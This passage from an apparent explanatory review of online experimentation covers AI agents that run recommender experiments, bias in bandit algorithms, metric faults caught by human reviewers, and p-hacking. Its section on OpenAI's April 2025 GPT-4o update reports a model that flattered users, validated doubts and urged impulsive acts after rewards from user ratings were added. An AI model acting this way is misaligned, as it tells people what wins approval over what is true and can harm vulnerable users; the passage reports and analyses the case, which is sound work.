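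Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system repeat a successful run before making the change permanent, and that it make no permanent change without a measure of the noise. For now, they expect the ratchet to waste trials more than it harms users, because people still decide what goes into A/B tests. If agents also controlled launches at a company, the same error could reach all its users.

### Checking whether a gain is real

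*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents from one of Meta's search teams that improve the model behind the suggestions people see when they tap the search box. In each round, the system trains about seven modified models and one "variance probe" to measure how much scores vary by chance. It keeps a change only if the modified model's prediction error is at least 0.0005 lower than the probe's.

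This is better than a fixed threshold alone, but the bar is low. Li and colleagues based it on the average difference between past probes. If those differences follow a normal curve, a useless change would clear the bar about 21% of the time. Several useless changes could also pass at once after an unlucky probe, since all seven changes are compared with it.

The system kept 325 of 1,097 changes (29.6%), so many of those it kept may have been worthless. Li and colleagues therefore treat the 325 as decisions about where to search next and rely on a live test to judge the result. The final model's error was 0.0224 lower than at the start, a drop about 45 times the threshold. In an A/B test lasting more than a week, the new model increased searches by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points. It also made the page slower, and Meta accepted the slowdown in return for the gain.

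An earlier version of this system maximised a measure of click prediction that gave too much weight to easy cases, in which people were heading straight for a particular result. Changes that looked good offline therefore often failed to help real users. This was a worse problem than noise, because more trials would not have fixed it. Engineers found the fault and gave the agents a new objective, with a weight of 0.3 on clicks and 0.7 on what people did afterwards.

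Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, also checks why a change worked. In the offline part of *AgentX*, an agent must state in advance how its change should improve the model and what the training logs should show if that explanation is right. One change added a gate, a part of the network that controls how much information passes through. The score rose by 0.0003, but the logs showed that the gate had stayed almost fully shut, so the system did not record the gain. After a one-line correction, the gate worked as planned and the score rose by 0.0022.

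This check can catch a lucky result that would pass a score threshold, but it doesn't test whether the score is a good measure of what users want.

### Agents that act on the live product

AgentX also runs A/B tests. People approve, revise, defer or reject each shortlisted idea before an agent writes the code. Another agent then assigns traffic, starting with a small release and changing only the settings on a list that engineers allow. When the results arrive, it recommends keeping the change, discarding it or extending the test. People review changes that cross a guardrail.

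In three weeks, the agents produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed the checks, 100 reached a live test and 10 qualified for launch. The AgentX team reports that the ten launches raised time spent in the app by 0.561%. Kohavi and colleagues reported about the same success rate, one in ten tests, for people at Booking.com and Netflix, so the agents' advantage was in the number of ideas they tested. At the usual significance threshold, about two of the ten successes could be due to chance.

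The main constraint had also shifted from a lack of ideas to a lack of room to test them. Nearly two thirds of the 268 rejected ideas were turned down because another experiment was already using the setting they would have changed.

Meta has given an agent more control over the live product but a much narrower choice of changes. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts a recommender every three days. In a video service, it decides how many candidate videos each source may contribute. The prompt tells the agent to choose only from the permitted settings. If its choices would exceed the computing budget, fixed code changes them to the nearest combination that fits. The system then applies the new settings directly, while a person monitors the effects.

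CORAL's first proposal slightly raised watch time but not the number of viewing sessions. In the second round, the agent moved too much of the budget and produced no significant gain. The third set of changes raised sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15%, at no extra serving cost. On another service, CORAL decided how much computing power to give different groups of users, which saved millions of dollars a year without a significant change in engagement.

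Azhar and colleagues argue that the agent learned from its earlier results, but three rounds are too few to be sure, since reasonable guesses could also have gone well at the third attempt. The agent's feedback can mislead it because it judges its last change partly by comparing the days before with the days after, and in a three-day cycle these fall on different days of the week. The A/B tests that Meta used to measure the gains do not have this problem.

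CORAL does much the same job as the Bayesian optimisers at Facebook and LinkedIn. Azhar and colleagues did not test it against one, so their results do not show what the language model adds.

### How inventive are the agents?

*AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the companies, tested how well seven combinations of language model and agent software could improve six recommendation models. Each run had 12 hours and one graphics processor. The agents raised scores by an average of 16.1%, but most of that gain came from newer types of model whose original settings left plenty of room for improvement. On models that predict clicks, the average gain was 3.1%. All the tests used stored data, so they don't measure the effect on live users.

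The agents rarely changed how a model worked. Of their 4,425 experiments, 59.0% combined the predictions of several models, 26.2% tuned existing settings and 6.6% adjusted the training procedure. Only 8.3% changed the model's structure, its inputs or its objective. Another language model classified the experiments, so the shares are approximate.

Tian and colleagues then gave one of the agents a library of ideas from published research and programming competitions. Its final scores were on average 13.35% higher than when it brainstormed its own ideas. The agent could evidently write the code for good ideas but had trouble thinking of them.

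The agents in these tests had no internet access, whereas Meta's search agents could read published research. Li and colleagues report that their team had never tried several of the agents' successful changes, though other researchers had published the underlying ideas. The largest gain at YouTube came from Wide & Deep, a design that Google researchers had published in 2016. So far, these agents have mostly found known ideas that suit a particular system. This is useful because engineers may not have time to try them all, but it depends on other people continuing to produce ideas.

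### Who makes the five decisions?

Meta has also built an agent that designs, runs and analyses experiments on its ad-ranking models on its own, as Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) explains. Engineers used to spend days or weeks on each cycle of forming a hypothesis, training a model and analysing the results, according to Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026). daily.dev's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)*, a summary of Meta's account, reports that three engineers used the agent to improve eight models, when each model had previously needed two engineers.

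The table shows who makes each of the five decisions in an experiment. A dash means that the division of work is unclear.

| System | What to measure | Which variants exist | Who sees which variant | Whether to believe the result | Whether to ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | People choose the main metrics; an agent rewrites the training reward | Agents, starting from a person's idea | Agent | Agent ranks candidates; people review the final metrics | People, after that review |
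| AutoLR | Engineers | Agents | Engineers choose what enters A/B tests | Fixed code offline; people after the A/B test | People, at launch review |
| AgentX | People | Agents; people approve the ideas | Agent | Agent, using statistical rules | Agent recommends; people review guardrail breaches |
| CORAL | People | Agent, from a fixed set of options | Agent | Agent | Agent, under human supervision |
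| MLE Agents | Engineers | Agents; engineers can redirect them | Engineers | Fixed threshold offline; engineers after the A/B test | Engineers |
| Ranking Engineer Agent | — | Agent | — | Agent analyses the experiments | — |

Agents now do most of the work of creating variants, which bandits and Bayesian optimisers left to people. Choosing what to measure is the part of the experiment that has been automated least. Even at YouTube, where an agent rewrites the training reward, people set the metrics used to judge the new reward.

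Whether an agent can launch changes alone depends partly on what it can change. CORAL can alter the live product without getting permission for each change, but only by choosing settings from a range that engineers have approved. At YouTube, NetEase and Meta's search team, agents can write new code, but people review the results before a full launch. This division is sensible because a mistake in new code is harder to anticipate than a poor setting.

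Agents may eventually run more of the experiment alone. Zhang and colleagues hope to extend AutoLR's automation to A/B tests and full launches, and Azhar and colleagues expect automatic guardrails to replace human supervision of CORAL as confidence in the agent grows. Li and colleagues want a person to remain accountable for whatever the agents produce.

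## What do we stop learning when an algorithm assigns the traffic?

A company can use an A/B test to choose a variant and to estimate how much difference the choice makes. Kuaishou's agents can do both because they run ordinary A/B tests. A bandit algorithm also chooses a variant, but it distorts the estimate because the results so far determine who sees each variant next.

### Why the averages come out too low

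The smallest example has three visitors. Pages A and B each have a 50% chance of getting a click. The first visitor sees A and the second sees B. The third sees whichever page got a click, or A if the results were the same. The four possible starts are equally likely:

| Result on A | Result on B | Page shown third | A's expected click rate | B's expected click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Click | A | 75% | 100% |
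| No click | No click | A | 25% | 0% |
| Click | No click | A | 75% | 0% |
| No click | Click | B | 0% | 75% |
| Average | | | 43.75% | 43.75% |

Both averages are 6.25 points below the true rate. The algorithm is more likely to show a page again when that page starts with a click, so the next result tends to bring a high early average back down, while a low one often stays as it is.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017), the source of the example, proves that the average for every variant is too low, in expectation, if the algorithm meets two conditions. A better record for a variant never makes the algorithm less likely to choose it, and the results of a variant the algorithm passes over don't affect its choice among the others. Epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and a common UCB algorithm all meet these conditions. The bias disappears only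 if the number of people who see a variant doesn't depend on that variant's results, as in an A/B test with a fixed split.

This underestimation can occur alongside the winner's curse, which makes results look too good. Over many repetitions of the example, each page's measured click rate averages below the true 50%, but the higher of the two rates averages 68.75%.

The bias can be large in a test of realistic size. Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, simulated Thompson sampling on 785 people, with true success rates of 55% and 45%. Over 5,000 runs, the measured rates averaged 54.7% and 40.5%. The average measured gap was 14.2 points instead of 10, so a company using these figures would overstate its gain from switching.

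### What happens to significance tests

Williams and colleagues also applied an ordinary significance test, with a 5% threshold, to the simulated data:

| How people were assigned | False positives (both variants at 50%) | Real differences found (55% against 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal random split | 5.0% | 81.2% |
| Thompson sampling | 13.4% | 56.2% |
| Epsilon-greedy, 10% random | 6.3% | 39.2% |

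Thompson sampling more than doubled both false positives and false negatives. When the variants were equal, one often had poor early results and then got too few people to correct them, so it looked significantly worse. When one variant really was worse, the algorithm soon stopped showing it, which left too little data to confirm the difference. Epsilon-greedy kept false positives low but missed most real differences because it also collected too little data on the worse variant.

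The final traffic split is a poor substitute for a test. In 33% of runs with equal variants, Thompson sampling ended with at least a 90% chance of choosing one variant. When there was a real difference, this happened in 87% of runs. If half of all tests involved a real difference of that size, only about 73% of the tests that ended with such an uneven split would have one.

Williams and colleagues had seen the problem in university classes, where they used Thompson sampling to choose the help students got with their homework. In one class, 60 students saw a worked solution, six saw a hint and two saw only the answer. By the end, the algorithm was giving almost every new student the worked solution. That may well have been the best choice, but the difference from the answer alone was not significant (p = 0.083), and two students are too few to show much about any kind of help. The algorithm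 also gave each rating ten times the usual weight, which made it settle on one kind of help faster. The instructors liked that results from early students could help later ones.

Running the test longer helps in some cases. Han (2026) proves in *Thompson sampling* that if one variant is best, the number of people who see each variant becomes predictable in a long test, and ordinary confidence intervals work. If several variants tie for best, the split among them stays random however long the test runs, and the ordinary intervals fail. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020) gives a similar proof for epsilon-greedy and UCB, and points out that a difference too small to distinguish from noise causes the same failure as an exact tie. Such near-ties are probably common at companies where only one idea in ten succeeds.

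### When customers change during the test

Conversion rates also change with the season, the weekday and the shop's own promotions. Suppose the shop splits 4,000 visitors a day equally between two pages for five days. A is slightly ahead, and Thompson sampling gives it a 76% chance of being better. The shop then holds a five-day sale, during which 76% of visitors see A:

| Period | Page A | Page B |
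|---|---|---|
| Days 1–5 | 420 of 10,000 (4.2%) | 400 of 10,000 (4.0%) |
| Days 6–10, sale | 1,216 of 15,200 (8.0%) | 432 of 4,800 (9.0%) |
| Total | 1,636 of 25,200 (6.5%) | 832 of 14,800 (5.6%) |

B was 0.2 points behind before the sale and one point ahead during it. If half the visitors had seen each page throughout, and the rates had been the same, B would have finished ahead, 6.5% to 6.1%. But most of the visitors who saw A came during the sale, when people were more likely to buy anyway, so A is ahead in the totals. An algorithm that uses these totals would now give A more than 99.9% of the traffic.

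This is a form of Simpson's paradox. In the strict form, one variant leads in every period and still loses overall. A fixed split prevents this because each variant's share of visitors stays the same in every period.

*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes live marketing tests at Amazon in which this happened. Thompson sampling assigned messages to half the visitors. The paper's own method, which splits traffic equally among the messages it hasn't dropped, assigned the same set of messages to the other half. In one test, the paper's method dropped a message after two weeks, while Thompson sampling ended up giving that message nearly all its traffic. The other messages had started to do better from about day 30, but by then Thompson sampling was hardly showing them. Towards the end of the test, the average reward was lower in the Thompson sampling half.

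In another test, Thompson sampling gave most of its traffic to the message that came last in the other half. Midway through, an ordinary test on Thompson sampling's data would have identified that message as a winner. These cases show that Thompson sampling can fail at its main purpose, earning reward, and that a company may not notice without a comparison group. They don't show how often it fails, because Fiez and colleagues, who were testing their own method, chose them from dozens for being interesting.

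### Late results and novelty

A bandit can also favor the worse option if people take time to respond. Suppose 6% of visitors to page A eventually buy, half of them on the first day and half three days later, while 5% of visitors to page B buy, all on the first day. After one day with 2,000 visitors on each page, 3% of A's visitors and 5% of B's have bought. An algorithm that counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a failure would send almost all traffic to B.

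When A's late buyers return, its rate rises to 6% and the algorithm sends most visitors back to A. Few of these visitors have had time to return and buy, so A's rate falls again and traffic can swing back to B. The shop could avoid this by waiting four days before counting any visitor, much as Microsoft's Decision Service waited ten minutes for clicks, but the algorithm would then always be four days behind. Van den Akker and colleagues say that delays are normal in industry and that practitioners have to estimate and correct the resulting bias.

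Novelty causes the opposite problem by making early results look better than later ones. Suppose regular customers try a new page out of curiosity. It converts at 5.5% in the first week and 4.8% after that, while the old page stays at 5.0%. After an equal split in the first week, Thompson sampling would estimate a 97% chance that the new page is better. If it updated the split weekly, only 840 people would see the old page in the second week.

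At the end of that week, the totals would be 5.04% for the new page and 5.00% for the old one, so the algorithm would still slightly favour the worse page. An analyst could not correct this by looking at the second week alone, because the difference between the pages would have a standard error of about 0.76 points, compared with 0.26 under an equal split. With an equal split, the analyst would probably still need more than six weeks of data to confirm that the new page had become worse, but could at least see its early lead disappear.

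### Repairs and their cost

Inverse propensity scoring corrects the comparison in the sale example by dividing each reward by the probability of showing that variant. If all 40,000 visitors had seen A, the estimate is 420/0.5 + 1,216/0.76 = 2,440 purchases, or 6.1%. If they had all seen B, it is 400/0.5 + 432/0.24 = 2,600, or 6.5%.

The corrected averages are unbiased, but they can be very noisy. In small simulations by Nie and colleagues, the correction made the mean squared error of epsilon-greedy's estimates 2.4 to 4 times as large. The noise also depends on luck, because a variant gets many visitors and a precise estimate if it starts well, but few visitors and large weights if it starts badly. As a result, the errors no longer follow a normal curve, and the usual confidence intervals still fail.

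Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, deal with this by giving less weight to the noisiest observations. In a simple version of their method, the analyst multiplies a reward from a variant shown with probability e by 1/√e instead of 1/e, so at a probability of 10% the reward counts 3.2 times instead of 10. The analyst then divides the total by the sum of √e over all visitors. Each visitor contributes about equally to the uncertainty of the estimate, so the errors follow a normal curve in a large test. In their simulations, intervals of this kind contained the true value about as often as they should, while ordinary intervals missed it far too often when the variants were similar.

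The method requires the company to log the probabilities and keep them from falling too fast, so the company has to show poor variants more often than a bandit with the lowest possible regret would. The method also assumes that users' behaviour stays the same. In the sale example, applying the method to each page separately would put A ahead again, by 6.3% to 6.0%. Hadad and colleagues suggest that weighting the differences between variants directly may be more robust to such changes in behaviour.

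Some corrections for false positives make real differences much harder to find. Williams and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling on equal variants to see how large a difference it produced by chance, then raised the threshold for significance accordingly. This reduced the false positive rate from 13.4% to 4.5%, but the test then found only 17.4% of real differences. A version with inverse propensity weights still had a false positive rate of 11.0% and found 35.9% of real differences. *Efficient Inference Without Trading-off Regret in Bandits* (2021) compares other corrections and reports a similar trade-off. A test like the one from Hadad and colleagues had slightly too many false positives, and one that controlled them better had extremely low power in small samples.

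Researchers have also changed the algorithm itself. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) reports that false positives fell somewhat when the algorithm started with a higher probability that the variants were equal. In *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026), an "optimistic" version of Thompson sampling kept the false positive rate close to 5% when three variants tied, and found more real differences than the standard version.

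Always-valid inference solves the separate problem of people checking results repeatedly. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one moment chosen in advance. If a team looks every day and stops when the result is significant, it has many chances to mistake random variation for a real effect. An always-valid interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout the test, so the team can stop whenever it likes.

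The drawback is a wider interval. With the formula used by Fiez and colleagues, the interval extends at least 3.0 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary one. The same precision therefore requires about 2.4 times as many visitors, though a team can stop early if the difference is large. Fiez and colleagues use these intervals to decide when to drop a variant. In a simulation based on a past test, their method had nearly the same regret as Thompson sampling and identified the best variant sooner than any of the alternatives. Thompson sampling almost never collected enough data to identify it.

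The simplest fix is to keep part of the traffic out of the algorithm's control. If the shop split 10% of its visitors equally between the two pages, an ordinary test on those visitors would be valid. But it would take 152 days to collect the 60,800 visitors that the original test needed, instead of about 15. Each day, the 200 people who saw the worse page would together make one fewer purchase than if they had seen the better one. The shop would therefore lose 152 purchases over the test, as many as in the original A/B test, even if the bandit sent the other 90% of visitors to the better page in the meantime.

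A minimum probability for each variant helps even when analysts use all the data. In simulations of contextual bandits, *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) found that corrected 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time when the algorithm kept every probability well above zero. In some settings, the intervals contained it slightly less often when the minimum shrank over time.

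### Knowing why a variant won

The shop's original test was based on the idea that people leave because the delivery charge appears late. If showing it earlier raises sales, the team might next try a simpler charge or free delivery above a certain price. If it makes no difference, the team can look for another reason people leave. A result of no effect is useful only if the estimate is good, and a large test that finds no effect rules out much more than a small one does.

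Suppose a bandit chooses among ten pages with different photos, wording and delivery information, and ends up sending 96% of visitors to page 7. The shop has a good page, but nobody knows which differences mattered, and the other nine pages have had too few visitors for anyone to find out.

Part of this problem comes from the choice of pages. An A/B test of the same ten pages would also be hard to interpret, while the bandit that Hill and colleagues ran at Amazon estimated the effect of each title and image. An A/B test also doesn't prove why a page sells more. The page that shows the delivery charge earlier might sell more because it looks tidier. But a fixed split gives the team enough data on the losing pages to check, for example, whether the gain came from customers with high delivery charges.

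### Should companies keep A/B tests for lasting decisions?

Spotify left bandits out of Confidence, the experimentation product it sells to other companies. Spotify's *What is a Multi-Armed Bandit?* gives several reasons. Product decisions involve many metrics, but a bandit maximises one reward and may send more people to a variant that harms another metric. Teams need to know how large an effect is, how certain it is and which users it applies to, so that they can plan later work. Data from a bandit are also harder to analyse.

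University researchers' simulations support the points about measurement. The objection about multiple metrics is weaker, because LinkedIn's automatic tuning used Thompson sampling with limits on other metrics. Spotify also says that in fifteen years of experiments, optimising a single metric has tended to make something unmeasured worse, but it gives no figures.

Spotify accepts bandits for choosing headlines, advertisements and similar content when feedback is fast and only one metric matters. On its home page, a bandit makes the small choices about the balance of music and podcasts, but Spotify ran an A/B test before deciding to install it permanently.

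Schmit (2023), in *Bandit vs. Experiment Testing*, makes a similar distinction between perishable and lasting decisions. Schmit worked at Eppo, which sells an experimentation platform and so also benefits when companies keep running experiments. His example of a lasting decision is a new sign-up process. It affects metrics that are hard to combine into one reward, and people who return to finish signing up should find the same process.

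Schmit defends using bandits for headlines. He argues that it is useful to know what makes a good headline in general, but that nobody needs a detailed study of each one. This is a good answer to the complaint about lost explanations, because an editor who learned exactly why one headline won could rarely use that knowledge before the article was out of date.

A news site can still miss what works across articles if it records only the winning headlines. Suppose it runs 1,000 headline tests a year with 20,000 readers each, and assigns 5% of readers at random. Each test then has 1,000 randomly assigned readers, which is too few to learn much about one article. Pooling all the tests gives a million, which could be enough to learn whether questions generally attract more readers than statements.

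Companies can also use "pure exploration" algorithms, which shift traffic to try to identify the best variant with as little data as possible. Van den Akker and colleagues say these are common in industry. With many variants, such an algorithm can reduce the number of visitors needed by dropping weak variants early, as the method from Fiez and colleagues does. Schmit points out that with only two variants whose results are equally noisy, the best it can do is split the traffic equally throughout, as an ordinary A/B test does.

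## What do human reviewers catch that the metric misses?

A fixed split gives an unbiased estimate of how much a change moves a metric. A reviewer still has to check whether the software recorded the metric correctly and whether a higher number means a better product.

### A bug that raised revenue

Microsoft's search engine Bing once ran a test in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012). Both metrics resemble the long-term goals of Bing's managers, who wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

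Besides searching again, people click more advertisements when the ordinary results are bad, because the advertisements look more relevant by comparison. To show why sessions per user is a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The random split determines how many users are in each group, so a test can't show whether a change attracts more users. Queries per session should fall if people find answers sooner, but they also fall if people give up. Since neither measure shows whether a change helped, the remaining one is sessions per user.

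Suppose Bing users average five sessions a month with two queries each, or ten queries in total. If bad results raise the average to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 11. If people then start using another search engine and return to Bing only 4.5 times a month, the total falls to 9.9, and Bing has lost a tenth of its sessions.

A bandit algorithm rewarded on either queries or revenue would have sent more people to the broken version. If queries per user had a standard deviation of 15, a difference of one query would be about 4.7 standard errors once 10,000 people had seen each version. Thompson sampling would then send more than 99.99% of new users to the broken version. With queries per session as the reward, later data might never reverse the shift, because people who leave for another search engine have no more sessions to count. A guardrail on sessions per user could have limited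 the damage if someone had added one, but a person would have noticed the problem just by typing a few queries.

A fault can also affect how the software records behaviour. In another Microsoft test, engineers added code that ran whenever someone clicked a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, but recorded clicks went up. Web pages usually report a click by sending a message to the company's server, and some messages get lost when the browser loads the next page. A delay gives them more time to arrive. If people click on 30% of pages, and the old version loses 5% of the messages while the slower one loses 2%, the recorded rates are 28.5% and 29.4%. An algorithm that maximises recorded clicks would choose the slower page.

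### Missing users

Another sign of a fault is sample ratio mismatch, where the split of users in the data differs from the planned split by more than chance would explain. Suppose the shop assigns 30,400 visitors to each page, but its log contains 30,400 for the old page and 29,500 for the new one. A gap this large would occur by chance in about two of every 10,000 tests.

The new page might load slowly, causing impatient visitors to leave before the software records them. If each page has 1,520 buyers, but 900 people who bought nothing are missing from the new page's data, the new page appears to convert at 5.15% instead of 5.00%. In a test ten times as large, that false gain would be statistically significant.

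Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a case in which a data fault reversed a test's result. A team at MSN increased the number of items in a rotating display from 12 to 16 and expected people to use it more. The data showed that they used it less, but the two groups were also not the planned sizes. Some people had used the larger display so much that the software mistook them for bots and removed them from the results. When the team corrected this, the larger display did better. A bandit using the faulty data would have favoured the smaller one.

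About 6% of Microsoft's A/B tests have a sample ratio mismatch, a figure Microsoft takes from *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan et al., 2019). At LinkedIn, the share used to be about 10% among tests that analysed only users who met some condition, such as reaching a certain page. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* for SRM Checker, a tool that detects the problem, no other company is known to have published a figure.

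Software is better than people at detecting a mismatch, since few reviewers would worry about 30,400 visitors in one group and 29,500 in the other. Microsoft's system checks for a mismatch before it shows anyone the results, and issues a warning if the p-value is below 0.0005. People then have to find the cause. The software may have assigned users incorrectly, redirected only one group to another page or made a mistake when combining logs. Microsoft's engineers have a tool that shows which kinds of users the mismatch affects and whether it was there from the start.

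The usual check compares the data with a fixed split, but a bandit's split keeps changing. A company that logs the probability of each assignment could still detect missing users by adding up the probabilities for each variant and comparing the total with the number of users in the data for that variant.

### Results that look too good

Experienced analysts also distrust surprising results. In one test that Kohavi and colleagues describe, metrics unrelated to the change moved in unexpected directions, and the effects were highly significant. When the team repeated the test, many of the effects disappeared. The problem was carryover from an earlier test, which had changed how one group of users behaved before the new test used the same group.

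A small p-value doesn't protect against faults in the test, because it rules out only chance. Suppose 1 test in 1,000 produces a true gain of 30%, and 10 in 1,000 have a fault that produces an apparent gain of that size. About 10 in 11 such gains are then false, however many users take part.

Kohavi and colleagues spent weeks or months on each of the five puzzles in their paper, with several people working on some of them. They thought this was worthwhile because a single test at Bing could change annual revenue by millions of dollars.

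### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model tailors its answers to win people's approval instead of making the answers better.

OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is the most detailed. It explains that the company's models learn from several reward signals, which rate answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and included more recent data.

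Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets a higher reward once user ratings make up over 40% of the total. If user ratings started with no weight and three changes each moved 15 percentage points of weight to them from the main signal, the flattering answer would come out ahead only after all three, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

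OpenAI's checks before the launch produced mixed results:

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Results were generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus sensitive topics such as suicide | No evaluation measured sycophancy |
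| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI decided to launch the model, beginning the release on Thursday 24 April and completing it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as they intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

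### Which decision failed?

The A/B test was probably accurate, because there is no sign that OpenAI recorded the ratings incorrectly or that the users in the test disliked the model. The first problem was the choice of metric. The test counted user ratings, and the new reward was based on the same kind of ratings. As with Cursor's published metrics, a good result therefore says little about whether the model's answers are better.

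OpenAI was also wrong to ship the update. It says it had to choose between withholding the update because of a few testers' impressions and releasing it because users liked it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, because none of the testers had explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Testers may also complain about many updates that turn out well. If one update in 20 is bad, and testers say that nine in ten bad updates and half of good ones feel slightly off, only about 9% of the updates they complain about are bad. Blocking them all would stop many good updates, but a 9% risk could still justify a short delay to find out what the testers had noticed. OpenAI had researchers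 studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, who might have helped. In its account, OpenAI does not mention considering a delay for further tests.

OpenAI said it would change its process in several ways:

- It would treat personality, deception, hallucination and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good.
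- It would include sycophancy in the evaluations before each launch and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model early and give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI published these commitments on 2 May, four days after it began the rollback, so they show what it intended, not whether the new process works. The best evidence that it works would be a launch that OpenAI blocked because of testers' concerns even though users in an A/B test liked the model.

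### What employees later told reporters

The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to its report, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but OpenAI overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

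The warning sounds stronger in the newspaper's account than in OpenAI's, where some testers had a vague impression. The newspaper also gives a different reason for the launch, which matters because people can return to a chatbot often without benefiting from it. Someone who relies on ChatGPT for reassurance may come back every day. Sessions per user, the metric Kohavi and colleagues preferred for Bing, would probably have been higher for the flattering model. People who return to a search engine have usually found it useful, but that is less safe to assume about a chatbot they talk to about their feelings.

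Some signs of trouble came before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, reports that in March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These figures don't measure the harm from the April update, which was fully available for only about three days, or show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

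### Do people stop a test when they like the result?

OpenAI's reviewers followed a pleasing result despite a warning. People who run ordinary A/B tests face a similar temptation because they can watch the results arrive. P-hacking means trying different analyses or stopping times until a result becomes significant. Suppose the shop's two pages are equally good and the team checks the data ten times at equal intervals. If the team stops the test as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, it will find a false difference in about 19% of tests instead of 5%.

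Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, looked for this behaviour in 2,101 tests that businesses ran on Optimizely in 2014. The software labelled a variant a winner or a loser when its result crossed a threshold, by default equivalent to 90% confidence in a two-sided test. Daily records let the researchers compare tests just below the threshold with tests just above it. The two groups should be almost identical, so if people stop many more of the tests just above, the threshold is probably the reason.

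One version of a paper on p-hacking in A/B tests estimates that 57% of experimenters whose tests came near the significance threshold p-hacked, meaning they stopped the test when the result was good. In their tests, p-hacking raised the share of significant results that were false from 33% to 42%. Another version, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), estimates that 73% p-hacked when the effect was positive, and that the share of false results rose to 40%. The gap between 57% and 73% suggests that the estimate depends considerably on the analysis, but both versions found that many experimenters p-hacked.

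Watching a test can mislead people even if they don't stop it early. Suppose a change has no effect, but the first day's result is 1% too low by chance. If the difference is exactly zero on every later day, the running average will be −0.5% after two days, −0.33% after three and −0.25% after four. The person who proposed the change may think users are starting to like it. Kohavi and colleagues often saw people at Microsoft make this mistake.

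By contrast, *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* examined 2,270 tests by 242 firms on a different platform and found essentially no evidence of p-hacking. If experimenters stop as soon as a result becomes significant, there should be unusually many final p-values just below the threshold, but the study found no such excess. An earlier version, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), explains that this platform also encouraged people to act on significant results. It moved results with p-values below 0.05 to an "actionable" part of the screen and changed their colour.

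The firms may have behaved differently because they had more to lose. In the earlier version of the study, conversion was the only target in 82% of tests, so a false winner could directly reduce a shop's sales. Berman and colleagues measured clicks anywhere on the page, which was Optimizely's default goal, and did not know each business's actual goal. They also note that advertising agencies sometimes test their own campaigns and can win more business by reporting a success.

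The studies' methods also differ. If a team sees a significant result on Monday but stops the test on Friday, the final p-value may be well below the threshold or back above it. The second study used only final p-values, so it could miss this kind of p-hacking. Its simulations suggest that it would have detected even a modest amount, but they rely on assumptions about how people decide when to stop. P-hacking is probably common in some companies and rare in others.

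Many winners are false even if nobody stops a test early. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, a study of 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform, estimates that 18% to 25% of results significant at the 5% level are false, mainly because about 70% of the changes have no effect. A launch review that approved every significant winner would ship the false ones too.

### How often do reviewers reject a winner?

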